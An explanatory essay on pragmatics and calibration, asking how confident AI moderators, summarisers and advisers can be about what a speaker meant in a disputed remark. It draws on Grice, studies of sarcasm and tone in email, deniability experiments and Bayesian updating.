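# How confident should AI systems be about what someone meant in a dispute?

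## What do people disagree about when they dispute what someone meant?

A remark can mean one thing to the person who makes it and another to the person who hears it. Pragmatics, the study of meaning in context, deals with how people infer meaning from words and where they go wrong. This now matters for AI systems too, because they judge disputed remarks when they moderate posts, summarise meetings and advise people who have fallen out.

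Suppose Ben joins a video call four minutes late, and Ana types "Nice of you to join us" into the chat, where everyone can read it. Ben takes it as a public reproach, but Ana says it was a greeting.

Ben and Ana agree about every word on the screen. They can still argue for a long time, partly because "what did that mean?" may stand for any of four questions:

- What do the words literally say?
- What did Ana intend to get across?
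- What did Ben understand, and what would a reasonable reader have understood?
- What may other people hold Ana answerable for?

The four questions can have different answers without contradiction. Ana may have intended a greeting while Ben and most of the colleagues on the call understood a reproach, and a manager may think Ana should have foreseen that. If Ana says she never meant it that way and Ben replies that everybody took it that way, both may be right. An AI system that says only "this was a reproach" hasn't specified which question it is answering, so nobody can tell how confident it should be.

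The literal meaning is the easiest part to settle here. Ana's words mean that it was nice of Ben to join. They don't mention the time, so any reproach must come from something other than their literal meaning.

### Meaning something, implying it and taking it back

The usual starting point for the question about Ana's intention is *Meaning*, by the British philosopher H. P. Grice (1957). On Grice's account, a speaker means something by an utterance when the speaker intends it to produce some effect in an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention. Three rings on a bus bell, for example, mean that the bus is full because the conductor means that by them, and the conductor can be mistaken. Grice set aside a different use of the word, in which spots on the skin can mean measles although nobody means anything by them.

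Grice imagines a man who wants Mr X to believe that someone is being too familiar with Mrs X. If the man shows Mr X a photograph of this, the photograph itself convinces him, and it would have convinced him even if the man had left it in the room by accident. If the man draws a picture instead, Mr X will believe something new only if he sees that the man is trying to tell him something. Grice counts the drawing as a case of meaning, but not the photograph.

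This definition is stricter than everyday talk about "what she really meant". Suppose Ana was irritated and it showed in her wording, though she did not intend Ben to notice. Her phrase would then resemble a spontaneous frown, which Grice treats as a natural sign of displeasure. She meant a reproach only if she wanted Ben, or the others on the call, to recognise that she was reproaching him. So Ben can be right that Ana was annoyed even if she meant no reproach. Grice also denied that people consciously plan everything they say. Ana may have typed a stock phrase without much thought, in which case even she may be unable to say exactly what she meant. Her speaker intent is what she meant to get across, even if it was unclear to her.

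A reproach in these words would be an implicature, something a remark suggests without stating it. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, introduced the term with a conversation about a friend who has started work in a bank. Asked how the friend is getting on, someone answers that all is well and that "he hasn't been to prison yet". The speaker has said only that the friend has not been to prison, but has suggested something more, perhaps that the friend is the sort of person to steal. The hearer can work this out in steps:

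1. The comment about prison looks irrelevant to the question.
2. Nothing indicates that the speaker has stopped cooperating in the conversation.
3. The comment becomes relevant if the speaker thinks the friend potentially dishonest.
4. The speaker knows that the hearer can see this, and has done nothing to prevent it.

Ben can reason about Ana in much the same way. Turning up to a scheduled meeting is not especially nice, she chose the phrase just after he came in late, and she must have known how it might look. He can conclude that she was drawing attention to the four minutes. *Logic and Conversation* describes similar reasoning about irony. When someone says "X is a fine friend" about a man who has just betrayed a secret, the audience knows the speaker cannot believe it, so they look for the nearest thing the speaker could believe, which is the opposite. *Beyond mock politeness*, a study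 of sarcastic questions, describes sarcasm as an attack made through insincere politeness, as when someone says "DO help yourselves, won't you?" to people who are already doing so greedily.

But the inference is weaker in Ben's case than in Grice's. The audience for "X is a fine friend" knows about the betrayal, so they can rule out the sincere reading. Nobody on the call knows whether Ana minds Ben being four minutes late, and people do greet latecomers with this phrase in good humour. The words and context allow both readings, and Ana is behaving sensibly on either one. The reproach is also vague. Grice observed that when a remark has an open list of possible explanations, what the speaker implied is correspondingly indefinite. Ana's remark might be a complaint about Ben's habits, a hint that the meeting had needed him, or a slightly pointed tease.

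Such disputes also persist because speakers can cancel implicatures. In *Conversational Implicatures (and How to Spot Them)*, Blome-Tillmann gives the example of someone who is asked about tonight's party and answers "I don't like parties". This suggests that the speaker will stay at home, but the speaker can add "but I'll go to this one anyway" without contradiction. Adding "but he is married" to "John is a bachelor", however, is a contradiction. Context can also cancel an implicature. If Ana types the same words to everyone who joins, including people who are early, they don't imply a reproach for lateness.

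Cancellability explains how Ana can later deny meaning what Ben understood without contradicting anything she typed, but it doesn't make her denial true. The timing also differs, because the party-hater adds the clause immediately, before any misunderstanding, while Ana explains herself after Ben has objected.

Even an immediate disclaimer can fail. In a case from the philosopher Weiner, a woman on a train hints that another passenger should make room, then adds that she isn't suggesting it, she is just curious, which makes the hint ruder. *Conversational Implicatures Are Still Cancellable* defends Grice against this case by arguing that a speaker who does not intend to cancel an implicature has not cancelled it. That may rescue the theory, but it doesn't help Ben much, because whether a disclaimer works then depends on an intention he cannot see. How far people believe denials is an empirical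 question.

Implying something also exposes a speaker to less blame than stating it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she answers "I have to work". If she does have to work but knows that she is going to the party anyway, she may be guilty of misleading Alan, but she has not lied. Similarly, someone who wants to criticise a colleague in public can imply the criticism and later deny having meant it. Someone who meant no criticism by the same remark can truthfully deny it too, and observers may be unable to tell the two apart.

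### What the hearer understood and what the speaker answers for

Some linguists think this focus on the speaker is misplaced. Mosegaard Hansen and Terkourafi (2023), in *We need to talk about Hearer's Meaning!*, argue that a remark affects the world through what hearers take from it. Their "hearer's meaning" covers what the hearer thinks the speaker said and implied, and any further inferences for which the hearer holds the speaker to account, including what sort of act the remark was. A hearer arrives at it from seven sources, among them the kind of conversation the hearer believes is going on, the remark's place in the sequence and the relationship between the two people. Guesses about the speaker's intention are another of the seven, but Mosegaard Hansen and Terkourafi give them no special status because they must rest on the other six.

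Their main evidence is a long Twitter thread. A man they call Mike entered an argument by asking "what on earth is happening in this thread?" Other users took offence, and Mike explained that the phrase was innocent where he came from. Miles, another user, replied that he was Irish, knew the phrase well, and took it to mean that the other side's position was too preposterous to understand. Mike's explanation did not persuade him, and Mike eventually suspended his account. The linguists chose this thread because it illustrated their model, so it cannot show how often people override a speaker's stated intention. It shows that two people who both know an expression can disagree about its force, and that a sincere-sounding explanation may not settle the dispute.

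Mosegaard Hansen and Terkourafi are also cautious about hearers. Their definition covers what the hearer takes, or "purports to" take, the speaker to mean. When Ben says he heard a reproach, he is reporting on his own mind, just as Ana's statement is a report on hers. Neither an onlooker nor an AI system can check either report directly.

Ben's actual understanding can also differ from a reasonable one. Leth (2019), in *Utterance Interpretation and Actual Intentions*, argues that responsibility for a remark follows the most reasonable interpretation, judged on publicly available cues such as the wording, gestures, what came before, what the people know about each other, and the kind of occasion. The speaker's actual intention doesn't determine responsibility, but interpreting the remark usually involves a guess about it, because the most reasonable reading is normally the best hypothesis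 about what the speaker intended. Leth offers no formula for reasonableness and relies on the observation that courts and ordinary people usually come to agree. A reviewer raised the problem of power, since a subordinate may have to answer for an unreasonable reading if the boss insists on it. Leth replies that this is an imposition, and that people challenge it as arbitrary because they expect reasonableness.

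Scholars also disagree about what the term "speaker meaning" refers to. Grice used it for a speaker's intention, but Haugh (2013), in *Speaker meaning and accountability in interaction*, proposes that it can refer to what others hold a speaker accountable for. Two scholars can therefore disagree about what Ana "meant" even if they agree on all the facts.

Legal systems have had to separate these questions, and different systems weigh them differently. Under section 26 of the UK's *Equality Act 2010*, unwanted conduct related to a protected characteristic, such as disability or race, is harassment if it has either the purpose or the effect of violating a person's dignity or creating a hostile or humiliating environment for them. To decide whether conduct had that effect, a tribunal must consider the person's perception, the other circumstances, and whether it is reasonable for the conduct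 to have that effect. Lateness is not a protected characteristic, so Ana's remark would normally fall outside the section. A London bus driver won a harassment complaint about messages concerning his disability because the tribunal relied on his reasonable perception of their effect, although it found no malign purpose. The Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld the employer's appeal in part in *London United Busways Limited v Sener* (2025).

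American criminal law requires more to convict someone of making a threat. In the US Supreme Court case *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the defendant had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, some of which envisaged her death. Colorado had convicted him because a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. The justices held that whether a statement is a threat depends on what it conveys to the recipient, but that even if it is one, the state cannot punish the speaker without proving he was at least reckless. This means he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would view the statement as threatening violence. The Court reasoned that without this requirement, people would hold back harmless speech for fear of a mistake.

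People sometimes act without settling what someone meant. Leth recounts that in 2016 a woman at Minsk airport joked that the TNT was in her bag, and security staff detained her and searched her suitcase. Even a low probability that she was serious could justify the search, because the consequences would be grave if she was. We can therefore infer little from the search about what the staff thought she meant.

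### Confidence and calibration

An AI system might report a 70% chance that Ana meant her words as a reproach. That confidence is calibrated if about 70% of the judgments the system makes with 70% confidence turn out right.

Suppose a system judges 200 disputed remarks, and there is an agreed way to find out afterwards which judgments were right. The system assigns 70% confidence to 100 of its judgments and 90% to the other 100, and 70 in each group turn out to be right. The 70% judgments are calibrated, while the 90% judgments are overconfident by 20 percentage points. A common calibration score squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, then averages over all the judgments. Here the score is half of 0² plus half of 0.2², or 0.02, where zero means perfect calibration.

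A single dispute can't show whether an AI system is well calibrated. Suppose the system says there is a 70% chance that Ana meant a reproach, and then a message turns up in which she tells a friend that she was just saying hello. This doesn't show that the system is badly calibrated, because three in ten of its 70% judgments should turn out wrong. Weather forecasters have the same difficulty. *30% of the time, it rains every time*, an explainer on the US government site Climate.gov, points out that nobody can verify a seasonal forecast from one year, and that its skill shows only over many years.

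Testing whether a system is calibrated takes a fairly large number of judgments. A calibrated system that makes ten judgments at 70% confidence will get five or fewer right about 15% of the time by chance. With 100 judgments, it will usually get between 61 and 79 right, and with 1,000, its accuracy will usually be within three percentage points of 70%. These figures assume the judgments are independent. A hundred judgments about Ana's messages are a much weaker test than a hundred about different people, because a system that misreads her dry style will misread it repeatedly.

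A system can also be well calibrated without providing insight. If 60% of such remarks in a workplace are reproaches, a system that answers "60%" every time is perfectly calibrated, but Ben learns nothing about Ana from it.

A weather forecast can be checked with a rain gauge, but there is no agreed way to decide whether an interpretation of a disputed remark turned out right. For instance, the claim that 70% of readers would hear a reproach differs from the claim that there is a 70% chance Ana intended one.

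### Three jobs for an AI system

How much of this uncertainty a system can pass on depends on what it has to produce.

A content moderator has to leave Ana's message up, remove it, restrict it or send it to a person for review. The rule it applies should make clear whether it must judge what Ana intended, as with a ban on messages meant to humiliate, or how a reasonable reader would take the message, as with a ban on messages such a reader would find humiliating. The moderator must choose an action even if it is only 55% confident, so someone has to decide how much confidence is enough, and that depends on the harm done by each kind of mistake.

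A summariser has to produce a record, often for people who were not on the call. If it writes "Ana welcomed Ben" or "Ana reprimanded Ben for being late", it takes a side without showing that Ana's meaning was open to dispute. Unlike the moderator, the summariser can avoid giving a verdict by reporting only that Ben joined four minutes late and Ana wrote "Nice of you to join us". If they then argued about it, the record can report that too.

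A mediator or adviser has to help people decide what to do next. A mediator hears both Ana and Ben, while an adviser may hear only Ben's account, given when he is already upset. Either can set out the possible interpretations, say how likely each one seems and on what evidence, and ask for missing information, such as how Ana usually greets people. They can also suggest that Ben ask Ana what she meant. Ben may well want a verdict instead, and he may act on it the same afternoon.

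## How well do readers recognise what a writer meant?

Researchers can measure how well readers recognise intent only when they know what the writer meant. Some tell a writer what to convey, such as sarcasm, and check whether a reader recognises it. Others collect messages that people have already sent and ask each writer for an author label, which is the writer's own report of what they meant. Readers in these studies usually do better than chance, but much worse than they think they do.

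### Tone in email

The best-known experiments are in *Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger, Epley and colleagues, 2005). In Study 1, students emailed each other sarcastic and serious statements. Readers identified the tone correctly 84% of the time, a good result but lower than the senders had expected.

Study 2 compared email with voice, using data from 29 pairs of students. Listeners interpreted nearly three quarters of the statements correctly. Email readers did no better than chance, yet they believed they had got 89% right.

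Within a single paper, readers' accuracy at recognising sarcasm in email ranged from 84% to about 50%, so neither figure is a sound general rate. Accuracy probably depends largely on whether the reader knows enough to rule out the sincere reading, which Ben could not do with Ana's message.

Study 3 was much larger, with 154 pairs, and tested other tones as well as sarcasm. Email readers identified 62.8% of the tones but believed they had identified 89.3%. Friends did no better than strangers.

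Kruger and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to egocentrism, the difficulty people have setting aside their own perspective when they judge someone else's. A sender who means to be sarcastic "hears" the sarcasm while typing and forgets that the reader gets only the words. To test this, Study 4 had senders read their messages aloud, either in the tone they intended or in one that didn't fit, before predicting how well the reader would understand them. Those who used the wrong tone were less overconfident, as the explanation predicts. In Study 5, people who emailed jokes greatly overestimated how funny the reader would find them. This is weaker evidence about misreading, because a reader can recognise a joke without finding it funny.

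If egocentrism is the cause, Ana and Ben could both be sincere and still be too sure. Ana heard a greeting as she typed and Ben heard a reproach as he read, so each may find it hard to see how anyone could take the words differently.

### Sarcasm labelled by its authors

The statements in these experiments were part of an exercise, but Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *iSarcasm*, used tweets that people had posted for their own reasons. They asked Twitter users for links to one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets they had posted. The users also explained why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rewrote it to give the same message sincerely. A linguist removed tweets with unclear explanations.

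One user thanked an author for being "so entertaining" at a book signing, and later explained that the author had berated them in front of a large audience. A reader who wasn't there has little way of knowing that.

Three outsiders then labelled each tweet in part of the collection, and the majority decided the label:

| | Most outsiders saw sarcasm | Most outsiders saw none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
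| Author meant sarcasm | 61 | 26 | 87 |
| Author meant none | 50 | 322 | 372 |
| Total | 111 | 348 | 459 |

The outsiders recognised 61 of the 87 sarcastic tweets, or 70%. They also saw sarcasm in 50 of the 372 sincere tweets, or 13%. Because there were more than four times as many sincere tweets as sarcastic ones, even this fairly low rate of false alarms produced nearly as many false alarms as correct detections. Of the 111 tweets that most outsiders took to be sarcastic, the writers had meant only 61, or 55%, that way. With so few tweets, the true figure could plausibly be from 46% to 64%.

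The outsiders' judgment is still informative. Of the 459 tweets, 87 (19%) were meant sarcastically, but among the tweets that a majority of outsiders called sarcastic, the share was 55%. When the majority called a tweet not sarcastic, it was right 93% of the time, compared with a base rate of 81%. Overall, the outsiders judged about 83% of the tweets correctly, only slightly better than the 81% they would have got by calling every tweet sincere.

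The 55% depends on how common sarcasm is, and here the survey's design largely fixed that by asking for one sarcastic tweet in every four. If *b* is the share of remarks that their authors mean sarcastically, and readers keep the same rates of detection and false alarm, the chance that a remark they find sarcastic really is sarcastic is:

$$\frac{0.70\,b}{0.70\,b + 0.13\,(1-b)}$$

This gives 84% in a group of friends where half of remarks are sarcastic, and 22% in an office where only one in twenty is. (Readers would probably adjust to the company they keep, so their detection rates would differ somewhat between the two.) The same impression of sarcasm can therefore justify very different levels of confidence, and anyone judging Ana's message needs some idea of how often she is sarcastic.

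Readers did worse on another set of tweets. Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm*, examined 407 tweets that contained a tag such as #sarcasm. Annotators who saw the tweets without their tags had labelled 217 (53%) as not sarcastic. This probably overstates how often readers miss sarcasm in general, because people may add the tag when they expect readers to miss the sarcasm. Some tagged tweets may also be about sarcasm without being sarcastic.

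A reader's background also affects how well they recognise what a writer meant. Oprea and Magdy (2020), in *The Effect of Sociocultural Variables on Sarcasm Communication Online*, collected tweets from British women and American men aged 25 to 34, then showed them to readers who did or did not share the author's background. Age and whether English was the reader's first language both influenced how well readers recognised sarcasm. When readers could also see the author's profile and surrounding tweets, the effect of language weakened but that of age remained.

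### Does knowing the writer help?

Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010) argue in *The closeness-communication bias* that people overestimate how much better they understand friends than strangers. This may apply to Ben if he replies that he has worked with Ana for years and knows her better than any stranger on Twitter does.

In two of their experiments, two couples at a time sat in a circle facing away from one another. One person said ambiguous phrases, trying to convey a meaning the researchers had assigned. For instance, "What have you been up to?" could express irritation that someone is late, interest in their wellbeing, suspicion of an affair or a playful guess about a surprise party. The other three each guessed which of the four meanings the speaker intended.

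Among 24 couples married for an average of 14 years, spouses were no more accurate than strangers at recognising what a speaker meant. But speakers rated their confidence that they had been understood at 6.3 out of 10 for spouses and 5.0 for strangers, and listeners' confidence showed a similar gap. Neither speakers' nor listeners' confidence correlated with accuracy. In the other experiment, with student couples, partners did slightly better than strangers, but by much less than the speakers expected.

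The sample of married couples was small, so the study could have missed a modest advantage for spouses. The game also removed much of the knowledge that helps spouses interpret each other. At home, a husband who hears "What have you been up to?" can guess that his wife is annoyed because he knows he is late for their seven o'clock dinner. In the experiment, the researchers chose what the speaker meant, so the listener couldn't use such knowledge. The study is therefore better evidence that closeness inflates confidence than that it never improves accuracy.

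A third experiment suggests why. One student told another which objects to move in a grid, and the listener could see some objects that the speaker couldn't. If the speaker said "the mouse", the listener might see both a computer mouse and a toy mouse hidden from the speaker. Listeners were equally likely to glance at the hidden object whether the speaker was a friend or a stranger, but they were slower to correct themselves with friends. They grabbed the wrong object in 24% of trials with a friend and 15% with a stranger. Savitsky and colleagues conclude that people keep track of a stranger's perspective because they know they must, but are less careful to do so with a friend.

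Riordan and Trichtinger (2016), in *Overconfidence at the Keyboard*, found that both writers and readers of emails were more confident than their accuracy justified. In one experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *You're Joking*, participants wrote emails to evoke a particular emotion and sent them to friends and strangers. Readers were especially confident about emails from friends, but their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

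It is worse for readers' confidence to be unrelated to their accuracy than to be too high on average. If readers who say they are 90% sure are right 60% of the time, and those who say 70% are right 40% of the time, an observer can subtract 30 points and still learn something from their stated confidence. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, no such correction makes it informative.

Holtgraves (2022), in *Implicit communication of emotions via written text messages*, did find a weak link between readers' confidence and their accuracy. Senders wrote texts to convey 22 emotions without naming them, and other people read the texts along with a short description of the situation. When readers chose from a list of emotions, their confidence on an 11-point scale averaged 5.8 for right answers and 5.4 for wrong ones. The senders' confidence was unrelated to whether the reader understood. The link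 may have shown up only in this study because Holtgraves asked for a rating after every message, whereas the married couples rated their confidence once a round.

### Everyday messages

Readers are much better at telling whether a writer's emotion is positive or negative than at naming it. In Holtgraves's experiments, they named the exact emotion in their own words only 20% of the time, under a strict count that rejected "mad" as an answer for anger. With a list of 22 emotions to choose from, they got 46% right, where guessing would give about 5%. When they picked the wrong emotion, they usually still got positive or negative right, 85% of the time in the first experiment and 91% in the second. Readers also tended to err on the generous side. In the first experiment, they mistook 27% of the negative emotions they misidentified for positive ones, but only 4% of the positive emotions they misidentified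 for negative ones.

The strongest challenge to the pessimistic view comes from *I get u* (Pollmann and Roos, 2025), which studied messages that people had exchanged in ordinary life. Participants found a friend's reply to an invitation, or an email from work or school, and rated on a nine-point scale how positive it had seemed. The sender then rated how positive they had intended it to be. Senders averaged 7.4 and receivers 7.3 across 171 text messages, compared with 6.9 and 7.1 across 61 emails. In both cases the researchers could rule out an average difference of more than half a point, which is evidence against the popular belief that people read messages as more negative than the sender intended.

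However, people can misread individual messages even when the average difference is near zero, because overly positive and overly negative readings cancel out. Senders' and receivers' ratings correlated at only 0.33 for texts and 0.38 for emails. From the published figures, one can estimate that the gap between the sender's and receiver's ratings of a single text had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, compared with about 2.0 if each sender's rating were paired with a random receiver's. The correlations are weak partly because nearly all the messages were friendly, so the ratings varied little. For the same reason, the study provides little evidence about messages that might be hostile.

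The way Pollmann and Roos collected the messages probably made this worse. Each participant had to choose a message and then ask its sender to take part, which few people would do with an email that had hurt them. Receivers rated all 361 emails 6.6 on average, but rated the 61 whose senders responded 7.1.

Pollmann and Roos also describe earlier work by Sillars and Zorn on business emails that the recipients had found negative. Outside observers rated the same emails as less negative than the recipients did. One email told all staff to work at least two Sundays a month, and the recipient was a churchgoer. An outsider can't see the offence without knowing that. A content moderator or summariser is often in the same position.

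*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well outsiders recognise the emotions in a writer's posts. In the study, 123 people labelled 729 of their own social media posts, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral", and other people then labelled the same posts. Averaged across the categories, outsiders of the author's own age group, gender and race found 29% of the emotions that authors reported, and 38% of the outsiders' labels matched the author's. Outsiders with different backgrounds did slightly worse, at 24% and 36%. A majority vote of five language models from 2024, now well behind the best, found more of the reported emotions (50%), but its labels were only about as likely to be right as people's (38%).

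These scores probably make the misunderstandings look worse than they were, because an outsider who chose "joy" where the author chose "excitement" was counted as wrong. But some mismatches were substantial. Authors often labelled a post neutral even though it contained emotional language, just as Ana might have typed a pointed phrase without feeling anything in particular.

### How far the results apply to real disputes

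Many of these experiments used students, and the iSarcasm contributors were mostly under 35 and nearly all from Britain or the United States. The 2005 email experiments predate most people's experience of texting, so readers and writers may have improved since. None of the studies covered workplace chat, where Ana and Ben had their misunderstanding.

Some experiments left out cues that people now use to prevent confusion. Research by Thompson and Filik, reported by the Association for Psychological Science, suggests that emoticons mark sarcasm more efficiently than extra words do. But 27% of the texts in Pollmann and Roos's matched sample contained an emoji, and readers were no less likely to interpret those texts too negatively or too positively than the rest.

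Most of the readers also saw only a single short text, with little or no history. Ben, or an AI system with access to the chat, could look at how Ana greeted the last ten people who came in late. Such evidence might improve accuracy considerably, but the experiments with friends and spouses suggest that people's confidence may rise even when their accuracy doesn't.

Finally, the writers had nothing at stake. A Twitter user who tells a researcher that a tweet was sarcastic gains nothing by lying, while Ana may have a reason to call her remark a greeting once Ben has complained. Real disputes also begin with a reader and a writer who disagree about what a message meant. Most messages cause no such disagreement, so people probably interpret ordinary messages more accurately than disputed ones.

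## How much should the speaker's own explanation count?

Ana knows more than anyone else about what she meant by "Nice of you to join us", but she also has the strongest motive to misreport it. If she meant it as a reproach, saying so means admitting that she embarrassed a colleague in front of the team, while she risks very little by calling it a greeting.

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people often choose indirect wording because they can deny it later. Mazzarella (2021), in *I didn’t mean to suggest anything like that!*, illustrates his reasoning with a driver about to get a traffic ticket. If the driver openly offers fifty dollars, a corrupt officer will let him go, but an honest one will arrest him. If he wonders aloud whether they could "take care of the ticket here", a corrupt officer can take the hint, while an honest one has too little evidence for a bribery charge and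 will write the ticket. The hint protects the driver because an innocent person might have said the same thing.

### Possible and plausible denials

Mazzarella's account of denial draws on relevance theory, which holds that hearers expect a remark to be worth the effort of understanding it, so they choose background assumptions that give it a point. Ben, for example, assumed that a comment on his arrival would be about his lateness. In a full denial, which has the form "I didn't mean that, I only meant this", the speaker asks the hearer to reinterpret the remark using different assumptions.

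Speakers can do this by adding, removing or swapping assumptions. A fundraiser who says "We're counting on you to show leadership" can claim to have meant volunteers as well as donors. Someone who invites a date upstairs to see some etchings can reject the assumption that such invitations are sexual. The driver can say he was asking whether the officer had a card terminal. Ana's denial removes the assumption that she cared about the four minutes.

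Speakers can nearly always deny having implied something, because they can cancel an implicature without contradicting themselves. Mazzarella argues that the denial is plausible only if the alternative meaning gives the remark some point and the hearer could have reached it with about the same effort he was already making. In an example from Grice, a referee for a philosophy job praises only the candidate's English and attendance. The referee could deny implying that the candidate is a poor philosopher, but the denial would be implausible because it would leave the letter with no point as a reference. It would be more plausible in a casual chat, where the same words might pass as small talk.

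In another example, from the philosopher Elisabeth Camp, an estate agent suggests that a couple would feel "more comfortable" in another neighbourhood. The couple differ from most of the neighbours in race or sexual orientation. The agent could claim to have meant that the area is full of young families, or that it has few boutiques. Mazzarella expects the couple to find the claim about families more plausible if a neighbourhood's residents come to mind more readily than its shops.

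Plausibility also depends on what the two people know about each other. If someone says "Steve is meeting a woman tonight" to a flatmate who barely knows Steve, the speaker may well not have foreseen that it would suggest a date. That is much harder to believe if the listener is Gina, who is well known to be in love with Steve. Similarly, Ana's denial is quite plausible if she hardly knows Ben, but less so if she knows their manager warned him about lateness the day before.

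Mazzarella treats plausibility as a matter of degree and explains what hearers find credible, which can differ from what is true. A dishonest speaker can pick the most credible alternative reading, so a plausible denial shows that an innocent reading was available, but not that the speaker intended it.

### What makes people accept a denial

Odermatt and Oswald (2026), in *On the plausibility of denials*, tested whether the alternative meaning a speaker offers makes a denial convincing. Their 99 participants read 16 short dialogues in which one character accused another of implying something. In an example from Odermatt, Paz Schmid and Oswald's *Deniability in ARgumentation and LINGuistics*, one sibling complains that the other always decides who does which chore. When accused of implying that the division is unfair, the first sibling denies it and claims to have meant "that I'd also like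 to decide which chores I do sometimes". Each participant saw some dialogues with a plausible alternative like this one and others with an implausible one.

In *An argumentative approach to deniability* (Odermatt, 2026), participants rated from 1 to 6 how well the alternative justified the denial, whether the speaker was in good faith, and how plausible the denial was. All three ratings were higher with a plausible alternative. The alternative accounted for roughly 15% to 22% of the variation in ratings (eta squared = 0.217, 0.161 and 0.149). The ratings were also closely correlated (above 0.77), so people who found the explanation good tended to find the speaker honest too. That may be unfair to an honest speaker who explains herself badly.

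A second experiment compared denials that offered an alternative with denials followed by something else, such as "Sorry that I gave you this impression". Participants thought that speakers who offered an alternative were trying harder to convince and giving more of a reason. The experiment did not test whether these speakers convinced anyone.

Odermatt and Oswald also discuss a real case in which many people rejected a company's denial. An American Eagle advertisement played on "jeans" and "genes" by saying that jeans pass from parent to offspring and often determine hair and eye colour. Some viewers accused the company of promoting eugenics, and it replied that the campaign "is and always was about the jeans". But people don't inherit jeans, so the company's reading doesn't make sense of what the advertisement said.

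People may also accept a speaker's explanation and still blame the speaker. In an online experiment, 507 people read about a speaker whose answer to a question left the listener with a false belief. In some versions the speaker stood to gain from this, and in some the speaker then denied having meant what the listener understood and offered another meaning. The odds of a higher blame rating were 1.86 times as great when the speaker had something to gain (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 2.91). The denial had no detectable effect on blame.

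In a companion experiment, 752 people judged what the speaker had meant. This time the denial moved people towards the speaker's version. So did learning that the listener's belief was false, even when the speaker denied nothing. Whether the speaker had something to gain made no detectable difference.

This combination is odd, because a motive to mislead is a good reason to distrust a denial. The researchers suspect that some participants were reluctant to accuse the speaker outright because nobody can prove what someone else meant. If so, the answers partly reflect what participants thought they could defend in an argument, which may differ from what they believed.

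A later experiment did find that denials can reduce blame, depending on how the speaker conveyed the message. It compared implicatures with "enrichments", unstated meanings that fill out the words themselves. In one story, a bartender says "I'll finish this cocktail and change the keg", which listeners understand as "and then change the keg". The researchers also varied how strongly the context pointed to the unstated meaning. For instance, a crowd waiting for drinks makes the order of the two tasks matter more.

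In the main experiment, 387 people each read one story in which a speaker broke an implied commitment, with or without a denial. Based on the published coefficients, a denial lowered blame by an estimated 0.6 standard deviations when the meaning was a weakly conveyed implicature, and raised it by about 0.4 when the meaning was a strongly conveyed enrichment. It made little difference in the intermediate cases. Explicitness and strength therefore both seem to matter, though the stories about implicatures and enrichments differed in content, which may explain part of the difference. Ana's supposed reproach is a fairly weak implicature, because the greeting also gives her message a purpose, so her denial is the kind that people tend to accept.

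### Are speakers held to what they said or what they meant?

In *Commitment and communication* (2020), Bonalumi, Scott-Phillips and colleagues argue that implying something commits a speaker much as saying it does. In one of their stories, Thomas invites James to a potluck lunch and adds that nobody shows up empty-handed. James replies "Sure, I'll be there!" and brings no food. In a second version, he replies "I'll bring some food". In a third, he gives that same reply even though Thomas has made clear there will be plenty for everyone.

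The 294 participants who read this story or a similar one were about equally unwilling to rely on the speaker again whether the promise was implied or explicit, but they were somewhat less inclined to say that the speaker had broken a promise if it was only implied. They were much more forgiving when nobody had needed the promise kept. A study of 255 people, using meanings closer to the speaker's words, gave similar results, but one with 310 people who saw a video or a comic strip gave less consistent results. Bonalumi and colleagues did not preregister any of the three studies.

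Other evidence suggests that speakers do lose less trust when they imply a false claim than when they state it. Mazzarella, Reinecke and colleagues (2018), in *Saying, presupposing and implicating*, had participants imagine that a projector was missing before a presentation. One colleague says that Louis removed it, while another implies this by saying only that Louis gave a presentation at the central office yesterday. Both turn out to be wrong. When asked which colleague they would go to for advice on a kindergarten, 30 of 41 participants (73%) chose the one who had only implied the claim, as did 35 of 50 (70%) in a replication. These figures include only people who agreed that the colleague had meant to imply it, so the preference doesn't come from thinking the implication was accidental. Participants showed no clear preference about which colleague to punish. Hall and Mazzarella (2023),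 in *Pragmatic inference, levels of meaning and speaker accountability*, also found that speakers lose more trust by stating false information than by implying it.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Mazzarella and colleagues made people choose between two speakers, which can reveal a slight preference, while Bonalumi and colleagues had each person rate a single speaker. A broken promise also leaves someone without food or a proofread thesis, however the speaker phrased it. People seem to hold speakers to what they implied, though somewhat less than to what they said outright.

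These experiments show what persuades people, but they can't show how often denials are true, because the speakers are characters in stories. An AI system that learned from people's judgments in them would learn to be persuaded by the same things.

### How far a denial should move an estimate

Bayes' rule gives a better standard. It says that evidence should change an estimate according to how much likelier that evidence is on one hypothesis than on the other:

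$$\text{new odds of a reproach} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if she meant a reproach})}{P(\text{evidence if she did not})}$$

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that Ana meant her remark as a reproach, which is odds of 1 to 1. Ana then denies it. If 90% of people who meant a reproach would deny it, and 98% of people who didn't mean one would also deny it, her denial multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92. The observer's estimate therefore falls only to about 48%.

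Next, someone finds earlier messages in which Ana used the phrase in an obviously friendly way. Suppose that 60% of people who meant no reproach would have such a record, compared with 10% of people who meant one. The record is then six times as likely if the remark was innocent, which lowers the probability that Ana meant a reproach to about 13%.

| Evidence | Likelihood if she meant a reproach | Likelihood if she did not | Chance of a reproach afterwards |
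|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | | | 50% |
| Ana denies it | 90% | 98% | 48% |
| Earlier friendly uses of the phrase | 10% | 60% | 13% |

The denial is such weak evidence because nearly everyone in Ana's position would make it. In *The Puzzle of Plausible Deniability*, Peet (2024) makes a similar point about the driver's hint. The officer knows that the driver will deny offering a bribe whether or not he offered one, so she learns almost nothing from his denial. Peet allows for exceptions, such as a denial that raises a serious possibility the officer hadn't thought of.

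The observer would learn much more from an admission. Using the same numbers, 10% of people who meant a reproach would not deny it, compared with 2% of people who didn't mean one. If Ana doesn't deny it, the estimated probability that she meant a reproach therefore rises from 50% to 83%.

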